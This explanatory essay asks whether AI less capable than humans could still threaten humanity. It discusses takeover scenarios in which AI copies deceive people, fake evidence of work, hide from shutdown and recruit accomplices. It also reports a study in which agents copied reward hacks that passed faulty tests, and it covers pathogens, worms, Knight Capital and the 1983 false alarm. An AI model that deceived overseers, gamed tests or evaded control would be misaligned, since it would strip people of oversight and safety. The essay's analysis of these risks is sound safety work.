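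He nevertheless thinks AI could be very dangerous without any of the more speculative technologies. To show this, he assumes someone has given an AI the goal of making Earth uninhabitable and that all safeguards have failed. The AI can't greatly improve itself, invent miracle technology or manipulate people better than the best human con artist. But it can do any mental task a person can, 100 times faster, with perfect memory and better planning. He compares it to a version of Google whose employees are all telepathic.

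In his most detailed scenario, the AI uses a stolen identity to open a company online. It poses as a reclusive engineer who has inherited money and wants to build robots, and hires an assistant to attend meetings in person. It invents extra employees on the company's messaging system so that the real ones don't wonder how so few people get so much done. Once the robots are good enough, they run the factory. In other scenarios, the AI pays people in cryptocurrency to do small jobs whose purpose they don't know, or plants malicious software in military equipment during manufacturing.

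Ricón acknowledges the weak points in these stories. Somebody would eventually notice a fully automated factory. The AI would need human helpers or many robots, and it isn't clear that anyone can develop good robots without trial and error and experts on site. The AI in these scenarios also plans better than any human, so they show that an AI doesn't need to be vastly superhuman to be dangerous, but not that a less intelligent one would be.

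### Switches, wages and secrets

Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off their servers, but he doesn't find this very comforting. The AIs could recruit people through deception, threats or promises of better treatment later, and have these people rent property and servers in their own names. Or they could stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing its work. Once they had a safe base, they could expand it until governments hesitated to attack it, as governments already hesitate to attack many fairly small countries.

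All of this requires secrecy, and a secret is harder to keep when more copies know it. Suppose each copy involved has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of giving the plan away. The plan then has a 37 percent chance of staying secret for a year with 1,000 copies, and a 0.005 percent chance with 10,000.

Identical copies might all keep the secret equally well, but they would also share the same flaws, so a trick that got one copy to confess would probably work on the rest. AIs from different companies would share fewer flaws, but they would have less reason to trust one another. Karnofsky tells those who expect a balance of power between the AIs of different companies and governments that it won't help if the AIs all side with each other against people. That is true, but the more varied the AIs are, the less likely they are to trust one another enough to do this.

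Money is another problem for the copies. Karnofsky expects each of them to have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader. As Grace pointed out, though, the income from an AI's work goes to its owner. Karnofsky again answers that human allies could hold the money, or that AIs could pose as customers, since nobody has to show up in person to rent a server. But the copies might not earn much. Traders are well paid partly because good ones are scarce, and 300 million more would change that. Li and Bye warn that demand may not keep up with the supply of agents.

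Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as individual AIs getting caught stealing or lying. He doubts these would be enough to prevent a takeover, because people in civil wars and revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

Grace also questions how much thinking AIs would do in total. Together, they probably couldn't take over the world if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilizations. The risk also depends on how much of their thinking serves their own goals, and how much of that they spend on taking over.

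Suppose, using invented numbers, that AIs do the work of 400 million people, that a tenth of this work serves the AIs' own goals, and that they devote a hundredth of that tenth to a takeover. The takeover then gets the work of 400,000 people. That is less than 0.01 percent of what 5 billion working-age people could do, but about three times the workforce of the Manhattan Project at its peak. A small share of the world's thinking can therefore be dangerous if nobody is watching it. If people notice, they can put far more minds on the problem, including the AIs that still follow instructions.

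### Would the copies act together?

Karnofsky assumes that the copies would coordinate, without giving a reason to expect it. There is now some evidence about how AI agents influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents pick up cheating from their teammates. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four fifths of which ran on a single OpenAI model.

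The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests for each problem was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. Agents that cheated wrote code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others could open a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

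Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. By the fourth round after the cheat appeared, 30 percent of the other agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12 percent if the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

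This shows that bad behavior can spread among agents without anyone planning it, but copying a trick is much easier than coordinating. An agent that copied the cheat got its own code past the test without needing the others to do anything or giving up anything for them. To overthrow humanity, copies would have to divide up the work, wait for the right moment and sometimes accept deletion so that others could succeed. The cheating didn't become a lasting common aim, either. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

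The results also cast doubt on the idea that copies are automatically loyal to each other. The agents in the networks all ran on the same model, yet more than half of those with a cheating neighbour stayed honest. A copy's behaviour depends on what it has seen as well as on its weights. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Even copies with the same goal can be rivals, for example if each is trying to keep itself running and there is room for only one.

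The OpenAI test in which around 700 agents helped break into Hugging Face looks more like joint action. Agents can also cause large-scale harm without coordinating. If millions of them have access to real systems, a bad habit that spreads among them could do a lot of damage, even if none of them is trying to take over anything.

### How weak could the copies be?

The tiger comparison is about an AI less intelligent than people, so it matters how far below human ability each copy could be before greater numbers no longer made up for the difference. Under Lanchester's laws, enough extra fighters can always make up for poor skill. Extra copies do so less reliably in mental work, because a plan can fail at a single step.

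Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and a copy fails if it gets any of them wrong. If a copy gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes the plan with probability $p^{100}$. The table shows how many copies would have to try independently for an even chance that at least one succeeds.

| Chance of getting each step right | Copies needed for an even chance |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2 |
| 90% | About 26,000 |
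| 80% | About 3.4 billion |
| 70% | About 2 quadrillion |

Karnofsky's 320 million copies would be enough if each got about 82 percent of the steps right, but far too few if each got 70 percent right. In this model, having many copies can make up for a moderate lack of ability, but it quickly becomes useless as that lack grows.

The copies are far more likely to succeed if they can check each step before going on to the next. Suppose ten copies try every step and can always recognise a correct answer. Even if each copy is right only half the time, at least one of the ten will be right 99.9 percent of the time, and the group will complete all 100 steps about 91 percent of the time. Without checking, copies this unreliable would need about $10^{30}$ attempts to complete the task.

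How weak the copies can be therefore depends largely on whether they can tell when they have made a mistake. In programming, they can often find out by running the code. They may also be better at judging work than at doing it. In Vaid's experiments, the reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat ran on the same model as the agents that cheated. But the copies cannot test a bribe before offering it, and an official who refuses may call the police. Large numbers of weak copies are thus most useful for work they can repeat in private until it succeeds, and least useful for dealing with people who will notice a failure.

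Some limits remain even with perfect checking. More copies won't help with a step that none of them can do. Ricón wasn't sure whether any number of undergraduates, given enough time, could achieve what von Neumann did. Some work also has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project can't be divided up, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times faster than one copy could. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that this kind of limit could slow AI progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

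## A single destructive ability

An AI that is bad at most things might not need many copies to endanger humans if it had one sufficiently destructive ability. Some things with no intelligence at all kill on an enormous scale, which supports this claim.

### Pathogens and a fungus

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. At the rate officials recorded for British India in 1886, tigers would have needed more than 300,000 years to kill as many. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) prints the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 as a single number that fits on one page. That virus killed 4 million people in 18 months.

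Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, adds that snakes bite about 5 million people a year and kill 100,000 of them. But a bite harms only the person bitten, while a virus copies itself inside its victims, who then infect other people.

Suppose each infected person infects $R$ others on average. After $n$ rounds, each original case has led to $R^n$ new ones. If $R$ is 2 and nothing slows the disease down, this number passes the world's population after 33 rounds. If $R$ is 0.9, an outbreak that starts with one person ends after about ten cases on average.

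Late detection matters for the same reason. If $R$ is 2 and each round takes five days, an outbreak that doctors discover after 30 days has reached 64 new cases per round. If they discover it after 60 days, it has reached 4,096, and quarantine is much harder.

Something that copies itself, spreads easily and goes unnoticed can also drive species to extinction. The chytrid fungus infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. In 2019 the ecologist Ben Scheele and colleagues linked it to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of them presumed extinct. Other researchers have questioned the evidence for many of these cases, though few doubt that the fungus has wiped out some species. Amphibians had been disappearing for years before scientists identified the fungus in 1998, and by then the trade in live frogs had helped carry it between continents.

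A deadly disease often fails to kill its last hosts because they live too far apart to infect one another. The chytrid fungus is less limited in this way because it infects many species, some of which tolerate it. Tolerant frogs can keep the fungus in a pond long after a more vulnerable species has become rare.

Humans would be harder to wipe out than a frog that lives on one mountain. They live almost everywhere, and they can work out what is killing them and stay away from each other. The fungus shows that an attacker can cause extinction without intelligence, but its victims couldn't respond intelligently.

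### Computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one that reached about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. The program checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway. Copies piled up until the machines became unusable. Morris apparently hadn't meant to do any damage, but estimates of the cost ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

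NotPetya, which Western governments blame on the Russian military, was far more destructive. In June 2017 the attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, after weeks of unnoticed access to the software company's systems. It spread automatically through company networks and made files unreadable. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk, which lost up to $300 million, had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. It could restore a vital part of its network only because a power cut had taken one server in Ghana offline before the worm reached it.

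Worms are still a problem. One that spread in November 2025 compromised about 27,000 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store their code, according to Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* (2026).

The Morris worm and NotPetya could use only the weaknesses their makers had built them to exploit, so people could stop them by fixing those weaknesses. A worm that found new weaknesses by itself would be much harder to stop. But the harm from these worms was mostly financial. Copying, spread and late detection determine how many victims there are, but not how badly each one is harmed.

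Sotos lists the loss of internet-connected systems as a possible threat to civilization, but calls this debatable because people managed without a global internet in 1995. In 1995, however, they had paper records and staff who knew how to use them.

### What an AI can reach

Sotos divides a threat into a "central system", which makes the decisions, and the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories or words. An intelligence that can neither communicate nor move anything is harmless, however malicious. A peripheral system can be deadly without any intelligence, as a large asteroid would be. Stalin wasn't superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos thinks he couldn't have done this in Switzerland.

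He therefore worries more about a malicious person helped by a narrow system, which he calls a savant. His main example is software that makes biology easier. Sotos argues that software with exceptional ability in biology must come before a superintelligence, because a superintelligence by definition excels at nearly everything. That order isn't guaranteed, because language models have gained many abilities at about the same time. But he is right that a person with a limited tool could be dangerous before any superintelligence exists.

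To work out how much risk a superintelligence would add, Sotos imagines $N$ people who could each end civilization, and gives each of them the same chance $P$ of doing so in any year. The chance that civilization survives for $y$ years is $(1-P)^{Ny}$. Setting this to one half gives the median time until somebody succeeds:

$$y = \frac{\ln 0.5}{N \ln(1-P)} \approx \frac{0.69}{NP}.$$

If 3,000 people have this ability and $P$ is one in a million, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is no more likely than any of them to end civilization would shorten the median by 28 days. A narrow system that doubled the number of people with the ability would shorten it by more than a century.

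Sotos also considers a much more dangerous superintelligence, with a 5 percent chance of ending civilization each year. It would add as much risk as giving the destructive ability to another 50,000 people, and he expects that many people to have the ability before such a machine exists. The last column of the table applies his formula to this case.

| People able to end civilization | Median time until one does | Reduction from adding an AI with the same $P$ | Median after adding an AI with a 5% yearly chance |
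|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | Under 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | Just under 4 years | 11 minutes | 3 years |

Sotos's conclusion that superintelligence adds little risk therefore holds only if people are already extremely dangerous or the superintelligence is not. With 3,000 capable people, the dangerous AI cuts the median from 231 years to 13. He recommends reducing the human risk first, but doing so would increase the AI's share of the remaining risk.

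The largest number in the table is also hard to believe. Sotos counted the people who published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them had been able to end civilization since then, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilization would have had only about a 14 percent chance of lasting until the end of 2026. Probably far fewer of them have the ability, or they are less inclined to use it than this assumes. Sotos allows that such an attack might take a lot of money as well as knowledge.

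His practical advice, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is to restrict access to the most destructive peripheral systems, as the United States has done with safeguards against unauthorised nuclear launches. These restrictions would help against a madman, a clumsy AI or a brilliant one. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for someone to manufacture the physical things its plan required, and people might stop it in the meantime.

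Biology is harder to protect. The same research produces medicines and weapons, and Sotos thinks attackers have a lasting advantage because damaging a body is easier than repairing it. An attacker can also choose one method, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.

### AI without goals of its own

Many accounts of AI risk concern systems that make their own plans and understand what they could do with power, but a person can supply both the plans and the understanding. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims or understanding of its own. The people who built it chose the target and spent years planning the operation. A more capable AI could likewise contribute to a catastrophe while remaining a tool.

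Making such a tool more obedient doesn't solve the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended, and that it may require very little autonomy from the system. Harm doesn't require malice either, because institutions can fail. A company might release a dangerous tool because a competitor is about to do the same, while each of its departments assumes that another has checked it.

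To some extent, this is true of any powerful technology, including dynamite, so police, export controls and background checks can help. People who misuse AI send messages and buy supplies, which investigators know how to look for, and one person can direct only a limited number of systems. But dynamite has only one use and nobody can copy it for free, while a capable AI could help the same person with research, deception and computer attacks.

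Users also have different goals from a misaligned AI. Most would-be tyrants want people to rule, so human extinction would defeat their purpose. One group gaining lasting control over everyone else is more plausible.

The forum post *Minimum Viable Exterminator* proposes minimum requirements for an AI that could kill everyone. The AI would have to design a method, carry it out in the real world and keep extermination as a permanent goal. It wouldn't have to match people at anything else, or even understand that it would also destroy itself. Commenters replied that these conditions are too strict, since human users could supply the goal and do the physical work.

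The post's weakest assumption, which it acknowledges, is that a small team of human experts could already do this in principle. Nobody has done it, and the post suggests that hardly anyone is both able and willing. An AI that gave willing people the ability would remove part of that protection, which is also Sotos's concern. The post estimates that a system short of human-level generality would have well below a 1 percent chance of success. Its argument therefore relies on large numbers of these systems trying, and faces the same doubts as any argument from repeated attempts. It also predicts several failures before a success, which would serve as warnings if people noticed them.

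### What extinction would take

Ending civilization is easier than killing everyone, and Sotos counts both as existential threats. A study by RAND, an American think tank, considered only extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the study in a 2025 Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

Vermeer, together with an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction if it tried.

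Nuclear war was judged to be a catastrophe that some people would survive. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people live in too many places. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but one that would be very hard to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, or about 100 in a city of a million, and the team thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find a way to reach them.

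Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to get these gases produced on a huge scale and hide this from international monitors.

According to the team, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

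- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep running after society collapsed, so that it could deal with the survivors.

The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. If so, a single destructive ability isn't enough to cause extinction. Human accomplices could supply the objective and much of the secrecy, but they couldn't easily supply the fourth, because they would be dying too. Vermeer still finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

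Requiring an objective seems too strict as a general rule. The chytrid fungus had none, and people drove tigers out of much of their range by clearing forest without thinking about tigers. Vermeer says none of his scenarios could happen by accident, but he chose three threats that people already recognise, so his results are weaker evidence about a threat that nobody has thought of.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control of humanity could have billions of years to kill everyone, and could even order some people to kill others. Isolated communities would then be much less of an obstacle. But taking and keeping control would require far more than one destructive ability, so the objection is mainly about powerful AI.

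### From software flaws to attacks

An AI's destructive ability can cause a disaster only if someone or something uses it. Software flaws provide some evidence of how often such abilities are used. A flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker might exploit, for example to read a hospital's records. Researchers list flaws in a public catalogue so that others can fix them, and AI has made flaws much easier to find.

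*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws for 2026 by 13 November, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the flood to searches with AI. The firm knew that attackers had exploited 1,363 of the flaws, or about 1.4 percent.

This percentage is crude because VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly known to be exploited, including flaws published earlier, by the number published in the same period. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks attacks on software, deliberately does not divide one count by the other. More organisations can now add flaws to the catalogue, so it grows even if nothing else changes. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also attributes part of the surge to changes in reporting.

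However, following the flaws from a single year gives a similar answer. Attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1 percent, according to CyberScoop. The rate seems similar for flaws that AI helped to find. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.8 to 2.2 percent, and it may rise as the flaws get older.

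Most flaws never lead to a known attack, partly because many are minor. More than 90 percent of recent reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were below the two highest levels of severity. Attackers also have limited time and prefer targets that are easy to reach, such as the software that runs websites. Most importantly, the people who look for flaws and report them usually want to fix them. The surge greatly increased the ability to do harm, but largely among people with no tendency to do so.

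A steady percentage of a growing total still means more attacks. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) counted 884 exploited flaws for 2025. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports a count by Google's security researchers that covers only flaws both disclosed and exploited within the same period.

| What was counted | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws, from the tracking site CVE.ICU | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November |
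| Exploited flaws, from VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by 13 November |
| Flaws disclosed and exploited in the period, from Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August |

All three counts for 2026 had passed their 2025 totals before the year was over, but the number of exploited flaws had grown more slowly than the number of published ones. The journalist Martin Hinton (2026) describes the same pattern in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, using figures from Cisco's security researchers. They found that the number of published flaws had risen by 105 percent in a year, while a US government list of exploited flaws had grown 37 percent faster than before.

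Garrity concluded in the summer that, for now, AI was more likely to help defenders than attackers. Later evidence is less reassuring. He counted 495 exploited flaws for the first half of the year. If VulnCheck's November figure measures the same thing, the monthly rate more than doubled after June.

Attackers are also getting faster. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Greig describes a case in which an AI agent discovered a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more had joined by the end of the week. An AI that looks for flaws for defenders can therefore help attackers who act before everyone has installed the fix.

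The percentage of flaws that attackers use is also a poor guide to how much damage the worst flaw can do. That damage matters more to whether one destructive ability is enough. Microsoft's October release listed 1,415 flaws, only one of which attackers had exploited by then. But NotPetya did its $10 billion of damage with a handful of weaknesses.

In May 2026 Google identified an attack tool that it believes criminals developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw. They planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding the flaw first. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered them. They had the ability and the intention, but they still had to carry out the attack competently.

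The 1.4 percent figure can't be applied to pathogens. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, and a computer that misses it can usually be restored from a backup. A vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and the deaths that occur before it arrives can't be reversed.

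## Power that people hand to unreliable machines

A tiger has only its own strength, but people can give a machine control of weapons, money or infrastructure. The machine can then cause harm without being very intelligent or having any destructive ability of its own. For example, a program that can only send orders to a stock exchange can ruin a company that lets it trade unsupervised with the company's money.

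### Machines that are too dumb

The computer scientist Alan Bundy argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb rather than too smart. Pedro Domingos, another computer scientist, similarly wrote in his book *The Master Algorithm* (2015) that people fear computers will become too smart and take over the world, when the real problem is that they are too stupid and have already taken it over.

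Bundy starts from the observation that machine abilities are uneven. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, couldn't move the pieces on a physical board. A person who plays chess that well can usually do many other things, so people assume the same of the machine and trust it with work it can't do. A medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it can't diagnose, and a doctor who has seen it get a hundred cases right may well follow the recommendation. Bundy wants designers to build systems that detect their own limits and warn users.

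He thought such errors threatened individuals but not humanity, just as a tiger can kill people without endangering the species. He made an exception for a dumb machine with the autonomy to use weapons of mass destruction. His exception implies that the threat to humanity depends more on what people have connected the machine to than on how dumb it is.

In the article, Bundy expected AI to remain a collection of narrow systems for the foreseeable future, but a single model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss a medical scan. This breadth may make misplaced trust more likely. Deep Blue only played chess, so people had no reason to ask it for medical advice, but a system that talks fluently about almost any subject gives its users few clues about where it will fail.

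### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made millions of unintended trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, reconstructed what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

The trouble was in a program called a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100 each. Its servers still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when it had bought enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether the old function still worked.

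In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When trading began on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on the old function, which kept sending orders after the customers had their shares.

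The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The loss pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

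The router did so much damage because Knight let it trade without an effective limit. The company had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

Employees had several chances to intervene. In the hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of them 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as warnings, and employees generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing, but nobody had instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those servers too.

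### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then reported four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The two countries were on very bad terms. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

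Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also didn't entirely trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He later described his decision as a 50-50 guess. Investigators concluded that the system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so the common claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war may be overstated. If he had reported the alarm as real, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and they might have noticed that the radar didn't confirm it. But they would have decided in minutes, believing that missiles were on the way.

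### Authority, speed and the chance to stop

The Soviet satellites made a more dangerous error than Knight's router, but their system could only raise an alarm, while the router could act on its error 1,500 times a second. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983, is Bundy's example of a system that would have combined the risk of such a dangerous error with the power to act on it. Satellites would have detected a Soviet launch and lasers would have destroyed the missiles within seconds, leaving no time for a person to approve the decision.

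| System | What it could do by itself | Time available | How people could stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's router, 2012 | Trade with the company's money | None before each trade | By disconnecting it, for which they had no procedure | More than $460 million lost |
| Soviet early-warning system, 1983 | Raise an alarm | Minutes | By reporting the alarm as false | No launch |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, as proposed | Fire lasers at suspected missiles | Seconds | They couldn't | Never built in this form |

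Bundy was one of many computer scientists who argued that the shield would probably respond to a false alarm and start the war it was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had reacted to a moonrise and to a flock of geese. He recalls that British defence scientists working on the project privately agreed.

Some invented numbers show why false alarms matter so much. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year, and a real attack comes once a century. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

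$$\frac{1}{1 + 100} \approx 1\%.$$

A machine with the authority to retaliate would start a nuclear war by mistake about once a year. If an officer has to approve each launch and wrongly believes one false alarm in 20, the rate falls to once in 20 years. A second check of the same quality lowers it to once in 400 years if it uses different evidence, but a second officer looking at the same reflections on the same screen adds little protection.

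Human checks take time, and a person may dismiss a real attack, so people are tempted to automate the decision. Human checks also get worse when a machine is nearly always right. Petrov was suspicious partly because the system was new, and an officer who had watched it work perfectly for ten years might have believed its warning.

Stopping a machine after it has started can be enough when the harm builds up gradually. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute the router ran. If the losses built up evenly, an automatic cut-off after one minute would have kept them below the $12 million fine the company later paid. In the "flash crash" of 2010, when fast trading programs helped send US share prices plunging within minutes, an automatic five-second pause in one important market helped end the fall. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile, so a person has to be able to stop the machine before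 it launches one.

Having people nearby isn't enough either. Petrov knew things that the satellites couldn't detect, and he was allowed to reject their warning. Knight's employees saw the disaster on their screens, but they didn't know the cause and had no clear instructions to cut the connection.

### Would people supply the missing steps?

Knight gave its software the one power it needed to ruin the company, but an AI would need many more to take over the world. In his 2026 essay titled *2023*, Dean Ball argues that a takeover involves too many steps for any AI to manage. Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy, expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade, but he thinks intelligence can't replace knowledge.

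Ball argues that some of that knowledge comes only from waiting or experimenting. Even a superintelligence with a map of a dry planet that is about to get rain couldn't predict exactly where every river and lake would be in 50 years. Other knowledge is scattered or secret. The chip manufacturer TSMC can make advanced chips, but no single employee knows how, and much of the employees' collective knowledge isn't written down. An AI that tried to take over would need to obtain capital, uncover hidden knowledge, deal with unpredictable systems such as economies, and get past many human checks. He thinks these obstacles together would stop even a misaligned superintelligence with no safeguards. If he is right, a less intelligent AI would have even less chance.

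One commenter on Ball's essay objected that predicting rivers is much harder than taking power. People can't predict them either, yet they run the world economy and build the machines that make advanced chips. The commenter concluded that an AI that could do every economically important job would have the abilities it needed to take power, but agreed that takeover is unlikely before AI reaches that point, because it couldn't keep itself running afterwards.

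Other critics think people will supply the missing steps by building AI into many systems. A company might let an AI pay its suppliers to save time, and an army might let one direct drones because its enemy already does. Hinton compares AI to a tiger cub that grows stronger, but these critics think AI will gain power because people keep giving it jobs.

Suppose an AI must get past ten independent obstacles to take over, and it has an even chance at each. It would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If people have already put it past seven of the ten for their own reasons, it would succeed once in eight, without being any more intelligent. The numbers are arbitrary, but Ball's argument depends on the combination of obstacles, so it weakens quickly as people remove them.

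Ball imagines a future version of Anthropic's model Claude that runs so much of America's infrastructure that people can hardly picture life without it. He raises this as a problem for alignment, because the next version would learn from its training data how dependent people had become. The example is also a problem for his argument about takeover, because the AI would already be using most of the capital and access it would otherwise have to acquire.

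*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 forum post, describes how competition could lead people to hand power to an AI. An AI company follows the advice of a system it doesn't understand, because companies that switch theirs off fall behind. Rival countries then automate their factories and armies for the same reason. By the time the AI turns on people, they have built everything it needs. The AI in the post is secretly hostile and far more intelligent than humans, but one commenter described a version in which it doesn't have to be either. If armies had handed their weapons to automated systems, a miscalculation could destroy enough of the world's food supply, energy and communications to return most survivors to Stone Age conditions.

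Ball's argument seems strong when applied to a weak AI that starts with nothing and tries to seize control. It doesn't apply to a weak AI that already controls something vital and makes a mistake, because accidents can happen without a plan. Ball also expects malicious people to do serious and possibly catastrophic harm with AI. He rejects only the stronger claim that AI is likely to wipe out or enslave humanity.

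### Keeping control of the physical world

Another commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* thought the post had conceded that governments should regulate what AI is used for rather than how intelligent it is. The commenter reasoned that nobody in the story would die if people kept control of the drones, robot factories and virus laboratories. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a fuller case for this approach in the 2023 article *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI.

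Lee points out that a rogue AI would start without workers, factories or raw materials. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, but he couldn't build one alone. He wrote to President Roosevelt, the government spent billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use the bomb. An AI with an idea for a weapon would be in Szilard's position. It would also need people who would help for months and keep the secret from their families. Lee doubts that an AI with no friends and no way to meet anyone in person could inspire such loyalty.

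He therefore wants to keep the computers that run power plants and pipelines off the internet and under the control of workers on site. He would also keep people in charge of military drones and nuclear weapons, and perhaps put a manual override in every self-driving car. Like the restrictions Sotos recommends, these precautions don't depend on how intelligent the AI is, and they also help against terrorists, foreign governments and faulty software.

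Lee's list of past attacks supports the case for manual control. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 200,000 people in Ukraine, but workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. An attack in 2021 shut down a major US fuel pipeline for a few days. An expert Lee consulted considered these and the attack on Iran's nuclear programme the three most significant cases in 15 years. Lee thinks such attacks would still be a nuisance if AI made them 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging. That seems too relaxed, because it would mean 20 attacks a year, some of which might cut off power to 2 million people. He is right that this would be far from the end of humanity, but people would surely die in some of those power cuts.

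The more serious difficulty is that automation is useful. Lee acknowledges that people may eventually hand much of their physical work to robots, and that a takeover would then become more plausible. He expects this to take decades, leaving plenty of time to change course. But changing course becomes harder as people forget how to do the work. Ukraine's electricity workers could bypass the computers because they still knew how to run the grid by hand.

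### When people ignore the danger

Lee's plan also requires people to carry it out competently. Some people argued in 2026 that discussions of AI risk assume too much competence. Most stories of AI takeover pit a brilliant machine against a fairly capable civilisation, partly to convince sceptics that AI could win even then. A less brilliant machine might be enough to defeat the civilisation we actually have.

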